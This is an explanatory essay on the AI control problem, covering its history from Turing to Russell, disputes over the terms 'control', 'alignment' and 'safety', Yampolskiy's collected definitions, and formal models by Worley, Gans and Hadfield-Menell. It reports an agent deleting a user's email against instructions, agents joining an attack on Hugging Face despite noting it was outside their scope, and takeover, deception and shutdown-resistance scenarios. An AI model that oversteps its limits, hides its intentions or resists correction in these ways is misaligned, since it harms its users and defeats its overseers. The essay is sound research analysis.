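# The AI control problem as a research field: its definition, its size and its tractability

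## What is the AI control problem?

The AI control problem is the question of how people can stay safely in control of AI systems more capable than themselves while still benefiting from them. People can control a computer by unplugging it, and they might benefit for a while from a powerful machine that nobody controls, but it is hard to have both control and benefits at once and to keep both as the machines improve. Researchers usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though much weaker systems already produce small versions of the problem.

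Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, ran into one of these in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own, to her email and told it to check with her before acting. She had first tried this arrangement on a small "toy" inbox. On her real inbox, which was far larger, the agent started deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", a step in which an agent condenses the record of its work so far to make room for more.

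Yue got her inbox back because she could reach the computer and because OpenClaw, which was no cleverer than she was, did nothing to keep her away from it. In its full form, the control problem concerns a system that runs on machines its owner cannot reach, resists the owner's attempts to regain control, and is better than the owner at predicting what the owner will try next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, reserves the phrase "loss of control scenario" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Yue's case does not meet that definition, because she could still get to the computer.

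### From Turing to Russell

Worries about machines taking control are almost as old as electronic computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the image from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. In another 1951 remark, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing imagined keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

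Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) why an off switch might not be enough. He cited a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. From this he argued that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given time, but the machine may finish its task long before they do. Control requires information as well as force, so an operator who does not know what the machine is doing will not know when to use a working off switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they get no feedback about their body's position.

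Wiener added a second danger, that a machine may pursue a purpose people do not actually want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may win on points even though the country is lost. If people cannot interfere once the machine has started, he wrote, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. This condition matters because people who can intervene in time can correct a badly chosen purpose. Wiener also doubted that good design could fully remove the tension between intelligence and obedience. Slaveholders had wanted both in their slaves, he observed, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

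I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, argued in 1965 that machines could quickly become far more intelligent than people, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

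Writers who quote Good often leave out that proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out. They also tend to omit the first sentence of his paper, which shows that he favoured building the machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In his proviso, Good expected people to learn the method of control from the machine itself. But they could trust its answer only if it were already docile, and making it docile was most of what they wanted the method for.

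Little came of this for decades. Bostrom remarks that the pioneers of AI believed machines would soon match humans, but mostly did not consider that machines might then surpass humans, and gave no serious thought to safety. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, describes most writing on it before 2000 as extremely speculative. It dates the start of more formal work to the 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and wrote about "Friendly AI", meaning benevolent AI that acts for humanity's benefit.

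The name "control problem" became common with *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose ninth chapter has that title. Bostrom defines it as the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do. He treated it as a new case of the old principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the chapter, describes two layers of the problem. A sponsor has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers have to get the AI system to do what they want. The first layer is familiar from any workplace, where an employer can ask for references, write a contract and go to court, but these methods would do little to control a superintelligence.

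Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to turn the whole Earth into a factory and to stop anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden et al. consider an attempt to fix the goal by telling the system to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. The system makes them, but it can never be perfectly certain of the count, so it counts again, and the surest way to raise its confidence is to convert the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. The example shows why adding another clause to the instructions may not help, but it is a thought experiment about an idealised machine that maximises a single quantity without limit, and Burden et al. caution that nobody knows whether generally intelligent systems will work like that.

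Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden et al. think the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. Its contribution is uncertain because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was transforming AI in the same years and would have drawn attention to the subject anyway.

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, criticised what he called the standard model of AI research, in which people specify a fixed goal and researchers measure success by how well the machine achieves it. If the stated goal leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine makes the outcome worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Russell's position as being that the central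 challenge is aligning machine objectives with human values, not intelligence itself. His argument repeats Wiener's warning about purposes from nearly sixty years earlier. Although the book's subtitle refers to control, its argument centres on alignment, and people have been confusing the two terms ever since.

### Control problem, alignment, AI safety, AI control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity want. It is the most popular approach to solving the control problem, but there are others. For example, keeping a hostile system on a sealed computer it could not escape would give people some control over it without making it any more aligned. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whereas it defines control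 as the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including the ability to halt it.

Control and alignment are different properties, so a system can have either without the other. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, ranks the combinations for an extremely powerful AI system. The best is a system that people control and that promotes human flourishing, and the worst is one that is hostile to their interests and that they no longer control. The paper ranks an uncontrolled but well-aligned system above a controlled but misaligned one, on the ground that alignment works as a failsafe if control is lost. That ranking is open to doubt, because people who still control a misaligned system can switch it off and try again, while people who have lost control of a benevolent one can only hope it stays benevolent. The paper also uses "the control problem" to mean only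 the question of who is in charge, whereas in Bostrom's usage, aligning the system would count as solving the control problem.

AI safety is the broadest of the labels. In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2016) used it to cover every risk from AI, including misuse, unreliability and poor security. He defined AI control as the part of safety concerned with ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing and do not competently pursue the wrong one. Value alignment, the study of how to build systems that share human preferences, was one aspect of control. Christiano's own blog, once called *AI Control*, had become *AI Alignment* by 2018, and much of what he had called "control" is now called alignment.

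Authors still disagree about what AI safety covers. Some include fairness, while others mean little more than alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes up a further objection from engineers who work on aircraft or power stations. They distinguish meeting a requirement from being safe, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt somebody. Treating "aligned" and "safe" as synonyms loses that distinction. Because definitions vary, a count of "AI safety researchers" and a count of "alignment researchers" can differ a great deal without either being wrong.

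Since about 2024, "AI control" has also been the name of a research programme that is narrower than the control problem and aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned.

### Yampolskiy's claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that some people consider the control problem the most important one facing humanity, and wrote that it "remains poorly understood, ill-defined and insufficiently studied". He kept those words in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, he called the problem "poorly understood, poorly defined and poorly researched".

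The later wording is a little harsher, since "poorly researched" can suggest bad work as well as too little of it. Nothing in the surrounding argument changed, however, and the sentence makes the same three claims in each version. They need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- The problem has no settled definition. To check this, one has to compare the definitions researchers have given, which Yampolskiy himself began to do by collecting several dozen.
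- The problem gets little work. This calls for counts of people, papers, money and computers, and for something to compare them with.
- Nobody knows whether the problem is solvable. Here the evidence is whatever proofs and arguments exist in either direction.

Yampolskiy's own texts complicate each of these claims. Shortly after calling the problem ill-defined, he defines it as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This definition is understandable, but it leaves "safely" and "in control" unexplained. The same 2020 paper that calls the problem insufficiently studied also mentions hundreds of papers and books a year on AI safety and security. These statements are compatible only if "insufficiently" means too little for what is at stake, or if most of those publications are about something other than the control problem.

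The paper makes two different claims about whether the problem can be solved. Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows the status of the problem "with any degree of confidence", and that it might turn out to be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partly solvable. A page earlier, he says he will show that it is not solvable. Perhaps the milder claim describes the literature as he found it and the stronger one describes what he thinks he added. For the stronger claim, he deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and every AI system now in use falls between these two extremes.

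All three claims also predate the growth of 2025 and 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that between January 2025 and February 2026, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems for the first time, and companies and governments pledged new money for protecting society against AI risks. A claim that a problem gets little work, such as the one Yampolskiy first made in 2020, goes out of date much faster than a claim that its definition is unsettled, which can remain true however much is spent.

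## Do researchers agree on what the problem is?

Researchers who write about the control problem mostly agree that they want to avoid a disaster in which capable machines do enormous harm and nobody can stop them, but they agree much less on what would count as avoiding it.

### Thirty-eight definitions

For his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy collected published definitions of the problem. He took the idea from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who had gathered many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a single formula. His own list has 38 entries from just under thirty sources. Four entries come from the economist Joshua Gans, three from Wikipedia and two from a Reddit thread, and the list includes Google's corporate AI principles as well as academic papers. Yampolskiy also included definitions of several related terms, such as "Friendly AI", "AI safety" and "the alignment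 problem", so some entries differ simply because they define different things. The list is therefore poor evidence of how common each view is, but it shows what people can disagree about.

One disagreement is about which AI systems the problem involves. Google's principles cover the company's ordinary products, which should be subject to "appropriate human direction and control" and give people a way to appeal. Ten of the 38 entries explicitly concern superintelligence or machines more intelligent than people, and an eleventh, by Russell, concerns systems with "an arbitrarily high degree of intelligence". A company can already check whether it meets Google's standard, but nobody can test Russell's yet because no such system exists.

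The definitions also differ on who should have control. Jan Leike and colleagues asked in 2018 for agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". Wikipedia's article described the goal as a superintelligence that would "aid its creators", and in *Human Compatible* Russell asks whether humans in general can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy". These goals conflict when a user wants something harmful. If someone gets a perfectly obedient system to design a poison, the user controls the system, but the company that built it probably does not, and the rest of humanity certainly does not.

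Researchers' views vary even more on what counts as success. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2006 that people should build AIs so that "they will not do nasty things", a standard that an AI would meet if it were switched off. Russell wants systems to stay "strictly under human control". Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann want them to "behave in alignment with human values". Yudkowsky wants the first powerful AI to carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", which could differ a good deal from what anyone wishes now. An AI built to Yudkowsky's specification would sometimes have to disobey a direct order, which would be a failure by Russell's standard.

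Finally, definitions of the problem also differ in how many systems somebody has to control. In a 2019 conversation, Christiano first describes the aim as "an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it", but elsewhere says that success means guaranteeing that "unaligned intelligences are never created". Dustin Juliano calls the second kind of problem the global version, which requires stopping every advanced AI from escaping human control, since one escape might be enough. Gans argues that an AI that builds a more powerful AI would face its own control problem.

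Yampolskiy reduces all this to the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". His wording reflects a position on each split. It covers only superior intelligence and puts humanity in charge. It requires safety, control and benefits together, which rules out both unplugging the machine and letting it rule as a benevolent dictator. It also refers to a single superior intelligence, because Yampolskiy assumes there is only one, on the grounds that several would be harder to make safe.

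But humanity has never given orders as a single body, so some person or institution would have to speak for it, and the definition doesn't specify which. It also doesn't specify how much benefit is enough, how long people have to stay in control, or what being in control consists of. Yampolskiy describes the result as a formal definition, but it is a question in ordinary English, even though a few of the entries he collected are mathematical.

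### "Please stop the car!"

Yampolskiy discusses what it means to be in control, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" He distinguishes four ways the car might respond.

| Type of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Whether, when and where to stop |
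| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Whether to stop |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the first rest stop | That the car should do something about a need |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout | Nothing |

Going down the table, the car takes better care of the passenger but leaves them less to decide. Stopping immediately on a highway could kill people. Stopping on the shoulder is safer, but the car overrules the passenger about when to stop. A rest stop is safer still, but the passenger has to wait while the car acts on its guess about why they spoke. In the last row, the car looks after the passenger's health without being asked, and Yampolskiy says explicitly that the "AI is in control" there.

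He concludes that people can keep control or hand it over to a machine that looks after them, but "neither option provides control and safety". He also argues that people are a source of danger because they give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so an obedient system is only as safe as the person instructing it.

The example supports a weaker conclusion. Safety rises down the table only if the car guesses right. If the passenger shouted because they smelled smoke, the car that stops at once may be the safest, and the one that drives on to a rest stop may be the most dangerous. The table also measures control by how literally the car follows one command. A taxi passenger who lets the driver choose where to pull over is still in charge, because they can say "no, right here" and the driver will do it. Yampolskiy's four types leave out whether the passenger can overrule the car, which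 arguably matters more than who picks the spot. His worry is stronger for a system whose reasons the passenger cannot follow, which is the difficulty Wiener saw with off switches.

### Limits, motives and targets

Bostrom divided the problem by method, into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control means limiting what an AI system can do, for example by confining it to a restricted environment or fitting it with a way to shut it off. Motivation selection means influencing its goals. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, an entry in an online encyclopedia run by the effective altruism community, lists four varieties: writing the goals or rules in directly, giving the system modest goals, having it work out the right goals by an indirect procedure, and starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it smarter. According to an account of his argument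 published by IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, Bostrom thought people would have to put either kind of method in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over them.

These are two sets of methods for one problem, and a researcher who works with one can accept that the other is also work on control. Christiano's definition of alignment is more restrictive. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose the AI thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to get what H wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Under this definition, an aligned AI can even build an unaligned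 one by mistake.

He excluded problems such as working out what people really want because he thought they were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment".

Christiano himself called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is not clear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. A system may not be trying to do what its training rewarded, just as few people try to maximise their number of descendants even though evolution selected humans for reproductive success. He thought "what H wants" was even more of a problem. Honest mistakes are also a difficulty for the definition. An AI that learns someone's preferences by watching them, using a bad theory of how people behave, could get those preferences completely wrong. It would still be trying to help, as it understood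 helping, but the person might find it hard to tell from an AI with hostile goals.

The question of what an AI system should be aligned with got a fuller treatment from the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets and finds a difficulty with each:

- Instructions, or what the person says. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and it did. An agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles earning points and never finished the race.
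- Expressed intentions, or what the person means. People sometimes mean to do foolish or cruel things, and a system that works much faster than they do will often have no intention to go by.
- Revealed preferences, or what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer. An addict's behaviour suggests a preference for the drug, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want very little. Many different sets of preferences would also explain the same behaviour.
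- Informed preferences, or what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Nobody can observe these directly, and a rational, well-informed person may still want to hurt someone.
- Well-being, or what is objectively good for the person. Theft can be good for the thief.
- Values, or what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Somebody then has to choose the values.

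Gabriel favours the last of these. He argues that because people will continue to disagree about morality, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, which doesn't require identifying the true moral theory first. Yampolskiy cites the article as showing that every target leads to unsafe or undesirable results, but he names only the first five and leaves out the one Gabriel defends.

His 38 definitions also include a sentence of Gabriel's about solving the technical problem so that people can "load" whatever values they like later. Gabriel calls this idea the "simple thesis" and raises it in order to question it. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, so they fit naturally with moral theories based on maximising something, such as happiness. A right that forbids certain acts, however much good they would do, may be harder to build in. If so, engineers who put off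 the moral questions may already have settled some of them through their choice of methods.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers tend to give users what their choices or clicks suggest they prefer, despite an emerging consensus that this is not enough. It asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences or should also consider everyone else an assistant affects.

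### Attempts to sort out the terms

Several publications have criticized this vocabulary. An online essay, *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, proposes replacing "alignment" with "Aimability" (whether people can point an AI at a goal at all) and "Goalcraft" (which goal they should choose). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a standard taxonomy and notes that "control" can mean either the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) looks at two research communities that both use the word "alignment". It argues that researchers in the safety community often treat alignment as a formal property that they can verify with benchmarks, a habit that critics have called "safetywashing".

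Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, proposes three questions about alignment instead of a definition. Anyone who calls an AI aligned should say with what aim (safety, ethics, legality, the user's intent), in what scope (the result, or also the way the system got it) and for whom (an individual or a group). Baum imagines a man who asks his AI assistant to book a table at a restaurant. The assistant gets the table by threatening the shift manager. If the man doesn't mind the threat, the assistant is aligned with him on both result and method, but it is still badly misaligned with society.

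In another of Baum's cases, philosophers discover the true moral theory and engineers install it in every household robot. The robots leave to do the shopping and don't return, because the theory requires them to dig wells for the world's poorest people instead. Even if people knew what was right, they would still have to decide how much say the robots' owners should have.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies three ideals behind the word "alignment". "Task reliability" means that a system competently does what its developers want. Christiano's apple-buying assistant would fail this test because it brought back the wrong fruit. "Social judiciousness" means that a system does not worsen harmful trends in society, such as polarisation or discrimination. "Takeover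 avoidance" means that a powerful future system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Task reliability applies to a model's measurable behaviour, social judiciousness to a model together with the society that uses it, and takeover avoidance to the goals of a machine nobody has built.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that people often do not really know what the alignment problem is. His own account is close to Yampolskiy's question. He thinks solving the problem requires people to build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control and become able to get the agents' main benefits safely. He distinguishes this from avoiding the problem, which means getting by without such agents, and from handling it, which means building them but being able to use them safely only for limited tasks, such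 as mathematical research.

The two accounts still disagree about some important cases. Carlsmith counts it as a loss of control only when AI systems seize power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. He does not count people freely handing over power, though he thinks it could turn out badly. Yampolskiy therefore counts a passenger who has chosen to let the car run their life as having lost control, but Carlsmith does not. Carlsmith also excludes an AI that destroys the world because a doomsday cult built it to, since that AI has not gone rogue. Yampolskiy considers malicious orders one of the main reasons human control is unsafe.

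Even the word "safe" has incompatible meanings in different attempts to clarify it. Baum defines safety as freedom from harmful malfunction, so a terrorist group's cyberweapon can be perfectly safe if it works exactly as the group intends. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, by contrast, argues that meeting a requirement is not the same as being safe.

Großmann (2026), who works at the same German research centre as Baum, doubts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that better coordinates would help much. Großmann argues that people often decide what they intended only after seeing the result. If an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its makers would have been delighted. But if transformers later did great damage to society, someone judging by results could call the AI misaligned. Fixing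 the target in advance avoids this, but people's values differ and change, and AI systems can change them. Großmann grants that Gabriel's fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says it only moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair.

The recent attempts have not converged on a definition. They agree more on how to write about the problem: Baum, like Jha and colleagues, wants authors to state what they are aligning and with what. Gabriel's list of targets has become a common starting point. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a literature review, adopts the list and settles on values, while Baum and Großmann both start from it but reach different conclusions. Critics of the word "alignment" have not persuaded other researchers to give it up, and they still use it in their own titles.

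### Which disagreements change the work

The definitions differ least on flagrant cases. Großmann describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that OpenAI had not intended this. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on, reasoning that its task was impossible and that other agents were doing it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called this a misalignment incident. The agents appear to have behaved badly under every definition on Yampolskiy's list, since they ignored their users' intentions, were not trying to do what their operator wanted, and did something nasty.

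Some of the remaining disagreement is only about words. Christiano gave up the name "control" because other people had raised concerns about it, and he said he had no strong view on whether "alignment" should refer to his problem or to another one, as long as his problem had a name. Whether alignment is about motives or outcomes is also partly a matter of labels, because people who ask only for good motives still want good outcomes. But the choice of label also involves a judgement about priorities. Some people think it urgent to help others understand their own values, or to protect those values from manipulation by AI, and Christiano's use of "alignment" excludes much of their work.

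Disagreement about which AI systems the problem concerns affects experiments less than one might expect. Researchers who worry about AI takeover have no superhuman system to study, so they test present-day models, often the same ones other researchers test. When a model cheats on a programming task, one researcher sees an unreliable product and another sees an early sign of hidden goals, so they may run the same experiment but disagree about what to do next.

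Jha and colleagues give the best examples of disagreements that would change what to do next. Getting chatbots to make up fewer false statements is progress for anyone concerned with reliability or misinformation. Someone concerned with AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent and better informed about its own situation, which would help a model with hidden goals deceive its overseers. Developers may also train a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing that looks bad. Users get a more presentable product, but the model may learn to hide its intentions, and anyone trying to catch a scheming model loses a source of evidence.

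Such conflicts do not establish their conclusion that no single ideal can unite the three. Parts of a single goal can conflict, and somebody then has to weigh them against each other. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage their kidneys, for example, but doctors do not infer that there is no such thing as health. Their examples of such conflicts are also mostly arguments about what might happen, and they leave it to future research to measure how often reducing false statements makes a model better at scheming. They concede that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for instance, may help against both takeover and social harms with little loss of reliability. Still, if even a few of these conflicts are real, two teams could both report progress on alignment while each made the other's problem worse.

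The choice between obedience and good values also matters in practice, because developers have to decide what a system does when its owner gives it a harmful order or tries to switch it off. A system that always obeys can do terrible things for a bad owner. One that acts on its own values can resist correction, so its developers may be unable to fix those values if they got them slightly wrong. Carlsmith thinks people should insist on being able to correct and shut down even a superintelligence. He also expects limits on what it can do to help keep it safe, whereas Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such limits are at best temporary.

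The work probably depends most on whether one system or every system must be safe. One company could solve the alignment problem by Carlsmith's definition while a rogue AI built by somebody else was already at large. He accepts this, partly to keep his subject technical and partly because the company would then have safe, superintelligent help in dealing with the other AI. If success means that nobody ever builds an unaligned system, as Christiano put it in 2019, the company's engineers cannot achieve it without laws, inspections and agreements between rival companies and governments. Großmann would require even more, because systems that are each aligned can still do harm together, and testing them one at a time would not reveal it.

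## Can the problem be stated in mathematics?

Yampolskiy's final statement of the control problem is a question in English, but others have stated parts of the problem mathematically, using decision theory, economics, game theory and control engineering. Each attempt makes one part precise and takes another for granted. Mathematical notation also makes mistakes easier to find, and some of the published definitions contain them.

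### Ranking outcomes the same way

An obvious approach is to compare what the AI wants with what people want. Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, announced a formal statement of alignment that makes this comparison in stages, starting with decision theory. Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Worley first considered requiring an AI to have the same utility function as humanity. This seemed too strict, because the AI will probably have preferences about things that don't matter to humanity, such as details of its own code.

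Worley therefore compared rankings instead. Write H(x) for the number that H's utility function gives to outcome x, and A(x) for the number that A's gives. A is aligned with H over a set of choices if, for every x and y in the set,

H(x) ≤ H(y) implies A(x) ≤ A(y).

In words, whenever H ranks y at least as high as x, so does A.

An AI that cares about nothing satisfies this definition. If A gives every outcome the number 7, then A(x) ≤ A(y) is always true, even though A ranks a famine equal to a good harvest. According to Worley's explanation of the formula, A was supposed to share H's preferences wherever H had any, and to be free to have its own where H was indifferent. The formula instead lets A be indifferent where H has a preference, and forces A to be indifferent where H is, because H(x) ≤ H(y) and H(y) ≤ H(x) are then both true. Changing each ≤ to < would fix this.

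That change does not prevent a second failure. Suppose a patient, H, has an injured leg, and an AI surgeon, A, ranks the possible outcomes in the same order as the patient but weighs them differently.

| Outcome | Value to H | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| A slight limp | 9 | 1 |
| Full recovery | 10 | 10 |
| An operation with an even chance of death or full recovery | 5 | 5 |

The patient values the limp at 9 and the operation at 5, so the patient would keep the limp. The surgeon would operate, because it values the limp at only 1. Almost every real decision involves a gamble, so an AI could pass Worley's test and still risk people's lives for improvements they barely want.

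The natural repair is to require A and H to rank gambles alike too. But if two agents both maximise expected utility and agree about every gamble, then A(x) = aH(x) + b for some positive number a and some number b. They have the same utility function in different units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The repair therefore restores the requirement that Worley had rejected as too strict. Even then, the AI might not make the choice H wanted, since it could have H's values but wrongly believe that the operation was safe.

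Worley also doubted that humanity has a utility function at all, because people's preferences are often inconsistent. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* gives another reason for doubt: people have several independent objectives that they cannot reduce to one another, and ethicists have proved impossibility theorems about combining them.

Worley's later versions replace utility functions with preference orderings, and then with relations between "noemata", the objects of conscious experience. In the final version, A has to learn H's values, and H has to know enough about A to believe that A shares them. Worley added the second requirement because H would otherwise have no way to check whether A was aligned, and kept the first because an AI might only appear aligned while H was observing it. This is an improvement, but the definition assumes that any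 artificial general intelligence will be conscious, so it doesn't cover a dangerous system that has no experiences.

### Interests, resources and power

None of Worley's versions mentions power. A pocket calculator with hateful preferences would be misaligned, but nobody would need a plan for controlling it. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, brought power in by treating the control problem as a principal–agent problem in a "jungle" economy. In this economy, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Taking things costs nothing, and the weak cannot join forces. When somebody in the jungle switches on an AI, that person has a control problem if three conditions hold:

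- The AI and the person do not have the same interests.
- The AI's ideal amount of resources is more than the total owned by the person and everyone who is no stronger than the person.
- The AI is stronger than the person.

If all three hold, the person loses everything. A powerful paperclip maximiser built by somebody with other interests meets all of them. A designer could try to prevent each condition with a different safety measure, by giving the AI the right interests, making it want little or keeping it weak.

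Read literally, the first condition is almost always true, because it requires only that the two utility functions differ, even if just in their units. Gans needs a test of whether two agents want the same things, which is what Worley was trying to write.

The second condition protects only the person who switches the AI on. Suppose ten people of increasing strength own one unit each, and the sixth weakest switches on an AI stronger than all of them. If the AI's goal is to get four units, it can take them from the four weakest people and leave its owner alone. Those four people lose everything, but the owner has no control problem by Gans's definition. An AI that left everybody's property alone but decided who won elections would not count as a control problem either.

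Gans used the definition to argue that a paperclip maximiser might restrain itself. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem as the human who switched on the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger and would use all the resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore never switch it on. It would have to trade for its materials, and people would be no worse off than before.

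Gans discusses two ways this might fail. A superintelligent AI might be better than people at writing down goals for the AIs it creates, though he thinks the specialist's uncertainty about whether it had finished would still cause conflict. More seriously, an AI might be able to increase its own power while staying committed to its original goal, in which case it would not need a specialist. Gans leaves open whether this is possible and accepts that the control problem returns if it is. The jungle also rules out ganging up on a dangerous individual, which is what people have usually done.

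### The assistance game

Gans starts, as economists usually do, from an agent that has its own desires. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell observed that a machine need not have any. If its designers could write down the right goal, they could program it in, so on this view misalignment comes entirely from their inability to write it down. The four researchers proposed a formal definition of the alignment problem that takes this inability into account, which other researchers now call an assistance game.

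The players are a human and a robot. At each step they both see the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action, h for the human and r for the robot. They then receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ), where θ is a set of numbers describing what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s, h and r. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

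The robot does not copy the human's desires. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee without wanting any itself. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes the same design as three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it can learn about them from people's choices.

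Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way would infer that θ was below one half, estimate it at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the information her choice gives the robot about θ makes its items worth 4.1 more to her.

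The example shows why watching people is not enough. Earlier methods for inferring goals from behaviour assumed that the person was doing the task as well as possible. A person who knows that a robot is learning from them has reason to behave differently, and a robot that ignores this will misread their goals.

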